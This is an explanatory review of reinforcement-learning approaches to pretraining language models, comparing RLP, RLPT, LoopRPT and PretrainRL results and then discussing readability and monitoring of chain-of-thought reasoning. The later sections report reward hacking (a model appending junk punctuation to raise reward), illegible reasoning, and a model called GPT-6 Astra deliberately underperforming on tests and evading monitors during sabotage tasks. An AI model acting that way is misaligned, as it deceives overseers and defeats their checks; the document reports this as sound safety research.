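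#### The slow copy and the thought tokens

After each training step, every weight in the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards its value in the current model. The NVIDIA team chose this lag as a compromise, arguing that a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero, while a frozen copy would become too easy to beat as the model improved.

In the published algorithm, however, the copy has no effect on the updates. It gives the real token the same score whichever thought the model generated, so that score cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. If the copy in the egg example had given "84" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.20, all four rewards would have been lower, but the advantages would have been the same.

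The team tried four rates of change for the copy and got overall scores between 38.8% and 39.5%. If their code follows the published algorithm, those differences are due to chance, so similarly small differences elsewhere in the study could be too.

Only the thought tokens receive a gradient. The full gradient of the expected reward would have two parts:

E [r(c) ∇log π(c)] + E [∇log p(x | context, c)]

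The first part makes useful thoughts more likely. RLP leaves out the second part, which is ordinary next-token prediction with the thought added to the context, so the corpus influences the model only through the rewards. Because the same network generates thoughts and predicts text, training on thoughts still changes its predictions.

The team could have applied the reward at every position in a document, but chose one random position per document to reduce computation. With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, one position requires generating up to about 33,000 tokens. Every position in a 1,000-token document would require up to 33 million. The shorter runs used 170 million tokens of text but rewarded thoughts at only about 100,000 positions.

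### How much RLP improved the models

The main experiment started with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and used 1 billion tokens of general pretraining text. A second copy of the model continued ordinary next-token training on the same text. All the models then went through the same supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows the published average scores in percent.

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
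|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Continued next-token training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

The averages contain an arithmetic error because the mathematics part divides the sum of five listed scores by six. Dividing by five gives averages of 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1 before further training and 41.6, 42.2 and 44.9 after it, which barely changes the gaps between the models.

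Most of RLP's early lead over continued next-token training came from tests of scientific and general knowledge. On the mathematics tests, RLP's corrected average was 38.1%, compared with 36.9% for next-token training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, next-token training lowered the base model's score from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%. After both models received the same further training, the next-token model scored 59.0% and the RLP model 61.5%. Supervised finetuning had evidently reversed most of the drop caused by next-token training, so the later gap of 2.5 points is the better estimate of what RLP added.

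#### The comparison with equal computing

Both models in the main experiment saw the same text, but RLP also had to generate thoughts, which takes extra compute. The NVIDIA team therefore ran a separate comparison in which RLP used 170 million tokens of questions and answers and next-token training used 6 billion tokens of the same kind. RLP averaged 43.4%, next-token training 38.0%, and the original model 34.2%.

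This is good evidence that extra compute alone does not explain the gain, although the compute match is only approximate. The team counted a generated token as using the same compute as a training token, and thought this favored next-token training because generating a token takes about a third as many operations. But RLP also trains on the thoughts, as with any other rollout, so each thought token takes about a third more operations than a training token. In a separate timing test on the same hardware, each RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a supervised step.

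The next-token training may also have been weaker than necessary. Its learning rate never exceeded one millionth, which suits reinforcement learning but is very low for pretraining. Tuning that rate separately would have made the comparison more convincing.

The source of the text made little difference. After 170 million tokens, models trained on academic papers, mathematics textbooks, web pages or question-and-answer data all averaged between 41.4% and 43.4%. This supports the claim that RLP does not need specially prepared problems. It also suggests that the models were mainly learning a general habit of thinking before continuing the text, since such different sources are unlikely to have taught them the same facts.

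The length of the thoughts mattered much more. When the team limited them to 64 tokens, the trained model averaged 11.5%, far below the base model's 34.0%. The trained model's average was 38.9% with 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048, then levelled off. Adding a KL penalty lowered the average by less than a percentage point.

#### The 12-billion-parameter model

The most striking improvement was in Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an NVIDIA model. The team applied RLP for 250 million tokens to a copy that had already trained on 19.8 trillion. This model averaged 61.3% overall, compared with 42.8% for a model that continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion tokens.

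The RLP model scored lower than the comparison model on AMC23, a set of competition problems (57.2% vs. 70.6%), and on MATH500 (78.7% vs. 80.0%). It scored higher on MMLU (78.8% vs. 54.1%) and MMLU-Pro (53.1% vs. 24.2%).

After both models went through the same further training, the RLP model's overall lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, with averages of 68.1% and 65.3%. It was now ahead on all the mathematics tests, but with sampled answers it was behind on MMLU-Pro (67.0% against 73.2%) and on the science test GPQA (49.6% against 52.2%).

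The shrinking lead suggests that the comparison model already had much of the knowledge but often failed to give an answer in the required form. An earlier copy of the 12-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, shows the problem more clearly. Before RLP it scored 11.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. RLP raised this score only to 13.1%, while accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 29.6% to 81.4%. The gain in mathematics may therefore come from both better reasoning and learning to finish a solution.

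Results for the smaller model also depend heavily on how researchers test it. *LoopRPT* quotes scores for Qwen3-1.7B of 62.5% on MMLU and 70.3% on GSM8K, while the NVIDIA team measured 50.1% and 54.2% for the base version. The 62.5% is higher than even the RLP model's MMLU score. The two sets of figures come from different testing procedures, and *LoopRPT* does not specify whether its figures are for the base version.

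### Sentences, hidden passages and internal steps

Requiring an exact match on a single token tests only a small piece of text and can penalize a good continuation for its wording. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, use whole sentences instead. In their method, developed at Tencent and abbreviated RLPT, the model either predicts the next sentence of a document or fills in a missing sentence using the text before and after it. Another language model then judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the original.

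After the egg question, for example, "The answer is 84" could earn full reward even if the document reads "Seven boxes hold 84 eggs." Li and colleagues at first required the prediction to match the meaning of exactly one sentence. This worked badly because one sentence might contain a single formula and the next a complete solution. They then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the following text, which made training more stable and led to longer reasoning and better mathematics scores.

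The models were Qwen3 and Llama base models that had first been trained to follow instructions through supervised finetuning. This step alone raised the Llama model's MMLU score from 4.2% to 59.4%, another sign that a base model's score can depend heavily on the form of its answers. RLPT then raised the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-4B from 59.7% to 64.8%. Its largest gain was for Llama on GPQA, from 16.7% to 28.3%, but this only took the model from below chance to slightly above it.

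RLPT also improved the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@1 of 29.9% with RLPT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and 27.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. The corresponding pass@8 scores were 53.5% and 49.8%. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that RLPT extends what the model can solve. Eight attempts are too few to tell, because Yue and colleagues often found that base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match models trained with reinforcement learning. The training data also included selected mathematics questions with answers, and no control model received the same amount of extra training on the same data, so the gain could come partly from the data rather than the reward.

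*PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose which passages to hide and then predict, which the paper compares to the way people actively choose what to learn. The method needs neither supervised finetuning nor a separate judge model. A model rewarded only for filling gaps correctly would do best to hide trivial words, so the method depends on giving the model some reason to choose difficult passages.

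#### Reasoning without written thoughts

*LoopRPT* applies the same idea to a model that can reason without writing out its reasoning. It starts from Ouro, a pretrained model that can pass its internal state through the same layers up to four times before predicting a token. Each pass earns a reward for raising the probability of the real token above the probability assigned by a slowly updated copy of the model, minus a penalty for using more passes. Because there is no written reasoning to sample, training adds random noise to the internal state to produce different attempts.

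The 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, while its average number of passes on them fell from 3.51 to 2.28. The study compared LoopRPT with continued next-token training from the same starting point, on the same data and for the same number of steps. On GSM8K, the original model scored 81.8%, the next-token model 82.4% and the LoopRPT model 85.4%. A third model, trained with GRPO on final answers, fell to 6.6%. That run clearly failed, so it is poor evidence of how well ordinary reinforcement learning could do.

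The largest reported gain was on MATH500, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model went from 20.6% to 37.0%. But the original version of the same model scored 71.7% on the full MATH collection, from which the 500 problems come. This gap suggests that the MATH500 result depends partly on the form of the answers, so the gain should be interpreted with caution. The 2.6-billion-parameter model improved by only half a percentage point on MATH500.

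LoopRPT also keeps a next-token prediction term in its loss and gives more weight to passes that earned a high reward. Removing this term and another that keeps the number of passes varied lowered the small model's accuracy on hard tokens from 34.8% to 33.8%. Removing the reinforcement-learning term and the KL penalty instead lowered it to 34.2%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reweighted next-token prediction.

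The methods differ most in what counts as a good prediction and in how much the starting model could already do.

| Method | What earns a reward | Starting model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong and colleagues) | Predicting the next token exactly | 14-billion-parameter reasoning model | 58.3% after further reinforcement learning, against 52.7% without the method |
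| *RLP* | Making the real next token more likely | Base models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 42.5% after further training, against 39.9% for continued next-token training |
| RLPT (Li and colleagues) | Matching the meaning of a sentence | Base models after supervised finetuning | 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, against 59.7% before |
| *LoopRPT* | Making the real token more likely in fewer internal passes | Pretrained looped models | 85.4% on GSM8K, against 82.4% for continued next-token training |

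The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because each study used its own tests and models.

### Replication and practical use

At least one outside team has tested Dong and colleagues' method, but that team developed a competing method, RLP. In the paper *RLP*, the NVIDIA team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each method on the same OmniMATH text. The model averaged 41.7% with Dong and colleagues' method and 43.4% with RLP. Dong and colleagues' method had an advantage because it rewarded several tokens per document, while RLP rewarded only one.

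In a second comparison, both methods rewarded about the same number of tokens in a set of questions and answers. Dong and colleagues' method averaged 35.7%, and RLP averaged 42.9%. In mathematics, Dong and colleagues' method scored 36.7%, barely above the untrained model's 36.0%.

These results partly answer the question that Dong and colleagues left open, since their method can improve an ordinary base model, at least when it rewards many tokens. The difference between the rewards may explain its weakness in the second test. If all the rollouts for a passage predict the wrong token, they all earn 0 and provide no gradient, whereas RLP can still rank eight unsuccessful thoughts by how much each raised the right token's probability. An independent group would need to tune both methods with equal care before the size of RLP's lead could be trusted.

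Practical use seems limited so far. NVIDIA experimented with RLP on unfinished copies of one of its own models. None of the papers on the four methods in the table reports a commercial product trained with its method.

### How close do these methods come to reward-based pretraining?

All these methods are reward-based finetuning by Han and colleagues' definitions. But as in reward-based pretraining, the model generates its own attempts and learns from rewards. LoopRPT is the only method in the table that combines the reward with a next-token prediction loss.

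These methods also address one of Han and colleagues' main complaints about passive data by letting a model find steps that the author never wrote down. If a text contains only "3 × 4 = 12", the model can generate "4 + 4 + 4" as a thought before the answer and earn a reward because the thought makes "12" more likely.

But the reward still depends on what the author wrote next. In a record of a human Go game, a thought that led the model to a stronger move than the player's would make the recorded move less likely and earn a negative reward. The misprinted "74" was a smaller example of the same problem. A reward for predicting the text could not have encouraged AlphaGo Zero to depart from human play. Rewarding continuations for quality or factual accuracy would make the reward depend less on the original text, but it would require a judge.

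None of these methods solves the problem of starting from random weights. An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1 in 40,000 whatever thought precedes it, so RLP's graded reward would hardly distinguish one thought from another. RLP also never trains the model directly on the real token, so the model would have no obvious way to learn the language it needs to produce useful thoughts.

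Inspired by Han and colleagues' argument, the NVIDIA team applied RLP to the copy pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. This raised the copy's overall average from 12.1% to 24.1%, which suggests that reward can be useful well before pretraining ends. Still, 4 trillion tokens is a thousand times as much text as Bansal and colleagues' small model had seen when it first benefited from reinforcement learning. The NVIDIA team also reported no comparison with further next-token training at that stage, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain required a reward.

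## How readable and controllable is the model that each recipe produces?

A model that learns from human text first is more likely to reason in words that people can follow. A model trained by reward from the start would have only the reward to shape how it reasons and behaves. But raw text also teaches a model to insult people, repeat falsehoods and behave in other ways that developers then have to suppress. The evidence on both sides is indirect, because it comes from models that learned from text.

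### Human text as an anchor

A rule that checks only for 84 at the end of the egg problem gives the same reward whatever the working looks like. A pretrained model still tends to write its working in something like English, because it starts out giving almost every other kind of sequence a tiny probability. A KL penalty strengthens this tendency, because the best policy under the penalty keeps nonsense unlikely unless it earns much more reward than ordinary text.

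A model with random weights has no such tendency. Suppose it learns arithmetic using ten symbols that appear in its working but never in the question or the answer. Swapping two of these symbols everywhere would not change its answers or rewards. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the symbols, and the reward does not favour the one a person could read. Designers could reward only steps in a fixed notation, such as Han and colleagues' "3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12", but they would need a notation and a checker for every kind of reasoning.

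Han and colleagues want to eventually transfer the trained network to language, which would give it readable outputs. It is an open question whether its written explanations would match what the middle layers compute.

A model can also learn from text what people mean by a request, including the parts they leave out. Someone who asks for a shorter report does not want a blank page, and human writing contains many summaries that keep the main points. A model trained by reward alone would learn this only if blank pages scored badly, so more of its behaviour would depend on the reward being right. For example, the Diplomacy agent trained by self-play became very strong at the two-player game without learning human conventions.

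### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, produced a simple case. The team trained small reasoning models on school mathematics problems. In some runs, they reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model earned extra reward for moving away from the reference model. They wanted to see whether it would develop effective reasoning that people could not read.

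Instead, the model often solved the problem in ordinary English and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Suppose the reference model gives an extra exclamation mark a probability of 1% and training raises this to 99%. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6. With a coefficient of 0.05, one of the values the team tried, the mark adds 0.23 to the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, five such marks add more to the reward than the answer does.

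The model kept its readable solution because it already earned the reward for correctness, and adding junk after it was easier than changing the reasoning. A model with random weights would not have a readable solution to start from.

### Does training without a penalty end in gibberish?

Han and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty is generally infeasible for a pretrained language model, because the model degrades until it generates gibberish that still raises the reward. They present their vector experiment as a test of this claim, but its main results are accuracy scores, which do not show whether the model's output becomes gibberish.

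Later training runs show that a model trained without the penalty does not always collapse into gibberish. Dong and colleagues' Reinforcement Pre-Training and most of Yue and colleagues' runs used no penalty, and the models still improved.

But these runs rewarded outputs for matching correct answers or real text, which nonsense rarely does, so the warning may still hold when the reward comes from a judge model. Correct answers also do not prove that the reasoning before them stayed readable.

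The SPAR team examined how sampling temperature affects the reasoning itself. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the school problems at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied output. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while the model inserted more and more odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". The model produced little or no such nonsense without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3. On a larger set of problems, the nonsense appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus.

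The model seemed to ignore the odd tokens, and the steps needed to reach the answer remained readable between them. At a temperature of 0.3, models' outputs often stayed fully readable even when the reward favoured moving away from the reference.

The models were small and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the team deliberately used some unrealistic settings. Still, the results suggest that the penalty is one of several training choices that affect readability. They do not show whether a longer run would teach a model to use the nonsense tokens in its reasoning.

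### Readability as reinforcement learning grows

Readable reasoning is useful to developers because they can use an automated monitor to check it for signs of harmful intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend such monitoring as one safety measure among several. The paper's contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

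The paper's argument rests partly on how transformers work. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information cannot flow back from a later layer to an earlier one. The model can process a result from the last layer further only by writing it down as a token. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text. People can usually understand that text because pretraining gives the model what the paper calls a strong "natural language prior".

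A transformer has to write out long reasoning because of its architecture, so one trained by reward from the start would have to do so too. But it would lack the tendency to use human language, which comes from the pretraining text, so it could reason in a code of its own. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues note that even existing kinds of model could in principle use tokens with meanings that people cannot decode.

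They also warn that more reinforcement learning could make pretrained models harder to read. Earlier language models were trained almost entirely on data that people had written or evaluated. A reward for correct final answers does not require people to write or evaluate the reasoning, so it may not favour readable reasoning. Developers could reward the reasoning directly, for example for its style, but the model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning that no longer reflects how it makes decisions.

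#### What researchers have found in existing models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a well-known example of reasoning that became harder to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, reported the more serious problem that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often generated random words and nonsensical phrases before giving a perfectly coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. In a post of the same title, the author thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never generated illegible text.

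Much of the evidence about the readability of R1's reasoning did not hold up. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of the test with the original code and the same 100 science questions, but with a different company hosting the model. Another language model scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
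| Share of reasoning scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

The higher accuracy at the second host suggests that the first host had not set up the model properly. The original author found this convincing and conceded that some of the study's claims lacked good evidence. The repeat covered only R1, so the results for other models may still be valid.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's models use language in unusual ways. *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that published excerpts of reasoning from o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use words such as "marinade" strangely. It also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.3-Codex mixed languages more than earlier models. The excerpts are few, and the similarities between the first three models might come from a shared base model.

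Reasoning written in ordinary words can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI researchers examined a model near the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities. In some tests, its reasoning about how it would be graded had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

Readable reasoning does not always explain the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Rewarding correct answers did not reliably make the written reasoning easier to verify or give it more influence on the answer.

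#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

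The main concern is therefore that Astra's reasoning reveals less, not that it has become unreadable. Astra also behaved better overall in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing two finished models cannot show how much of the difference between them came from reinforcement learning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped transformers, the type of model trained in *LoopRPT*. Looped transformers can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts in the report worried mostly that other developers would take the technique further.

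All these models learned from text before heavy reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls early research there as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". The results are therefore only indirect evidence about reward-based pretraining. If models that start with human language can become harder to monitor, there is even less reason to expect readable reasoning from a model that starts without it. But the results cannot show how unreadable such a model's reasoning would be, or whether a better reward would solve the problem.

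### What raw text teaches

Anchoring a model to internet text has a drawback, because the model also learns to produce the insults, private details and bad code in that text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that developers should discourage this behaviour from the start instead of trying to remove it later. They noted that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data.

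*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* trained models with 124 million parameters from random weights on 3.32 billion tokens. It compared ordinary next-token prediction with five objectives that used automatic scores for each sentence or line of the training text. The scores measured offensive language in one set of experiments, personal information in another, and violations of a Python style guide in a third.

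| Objective | How it uses the scores |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Discards documents with low average scores |
| Conditional training | Adds a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes the tokens in low-scoring passages less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives high-scoring passages more weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights passages by how far their scores exceed a predicted score |

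Conditional training gave the best overall balance between reducing unwanted text and preserving ability. It puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence, and the model learns to associate the marker with the text that follows. The model still learns to predict bad sentences, so it keeps the other information in them. To generate text, it starts from the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, a drop of 92%. Performance on language tests stayed about the same, but the model trained on code was worse at programming than its ordinarily trained counterpart.

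Starting feedback early also reduced unwanted text. In the experiments on personal information, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 when conditional training lasted throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only about the last tenth. The model with early feedback was also harder to attack. Its score took ten rounds of increasingly effective hostile prompts to reach the level that a model with later feedback reached after one. But the scores of all the models kept rising as the attacks continued.

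These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny and the scorers measured narrow features of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues also left reinforcement learning with a KL penalty out of the comparison, because it did worse than supervised finetuning when they tried it. The study is therefore evidence that early feedback works better than late feedback when the methods are similar, but it does not show that early feedback would beat the best current reward-based finetuning.

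Developers now work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to the grading in reinforcement learning. According to a LessWrong summary of *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki divides alignment methods into reinforcement learning towards goals and better generalisation from pretraining data, and OpenAI invests heavily in both.

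### Scoring existing text and rewarding new text

The five objectives in the 2023 study applied scores to text that people had already written, whereas reward-based pretraining would reward the model for its own samples. To see the difference, suppose answers A, B and C make up 70%, 29% and 1% of the corpus and have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. If conditional training marks every answer with a reward above 0.5 as "good", a model that has learned the markers perfectly will give B after the "good" marker 97% of the time and C 3% of the time. It no longer gives A, but C is still rare because it was rare in the corpus.

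Reward-weighted regression multiplies each answer's weight by exp(r/β), so its ideal result is the same as that of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reference model matches the corpus. But reward-weighted regression can learn only from answers in the corpus, whereas reinforcement learning could also discover and reinforce a better answer D.

Scoring existing text also limits reward hacking. Suppose a toxicity scorer mistakenly gives its best score to long strings of punctuation. This mistake affects conditional training only if the corpus contains such strings. A model that learns from its own samples may generate such a string by chance, earn a high reward and then generate more of them. But rewarding the model's own samples can also correct mistakes that never appear in the corpus.

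#### True answers against the model's own errors

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) combine outside text with the model's own output to reduce factual errors. They argue that next-token prediction can make common facts override rare ones. If a corpus mentions Brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to associate shoes with red and give the wrong colour for Brand B.

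The method starts with a fact from a structured database. It prompts the model to complete the fact, searches for the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, and removes the correct one. Training should then make the remaining answers, which are false, less likely.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rewards a model for favouring one answer over another more strongly than a frozen copy of the original model does. The model can earn this reward by making the false answer less likely without making the true answer more likely, so Liu and colleagues add ordinary next-token training on the true statement. The table gives percent accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

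| Further training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| Next-token prediction only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 |
| DPO only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| PretrainRL | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

DPO alone made all three models worse, so the method depends on next-token prediction. For Qwen3-4B, the correct answer was among the model's most likely answers for 32% of questions before further training, 60% after next-token prediction and 66% after PretrainRL. Most of the improvement in whether the model could produce the fact therefore came from next-token prediction. Adding DPO then made the correct answer the model's top answer more often. The gain for Llama is harder to interpret, because next-token prediction unexpectedly made that model worse.

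Despite its name, PretrainRL further trains finished base models. It takes true answers from a database and only the false ones from the model, so it is useful for correcting a model's errors about recorded facts, but it cannot reward a true answer that nobody has recorded.

#### Using a judge model

Tan and colleagues' experiment at Meta came closer to reward-based pretraining, since it started from random weights in one setup and let a judge choose the model's own continuation over a rewritten one. Training could therefore favour text that was better than the original document. The judge had learned from human text, so human text still constrained the new model, but partly through the judge. A model trained this way can learn good behaviour that is rare in its corpus, but it can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.
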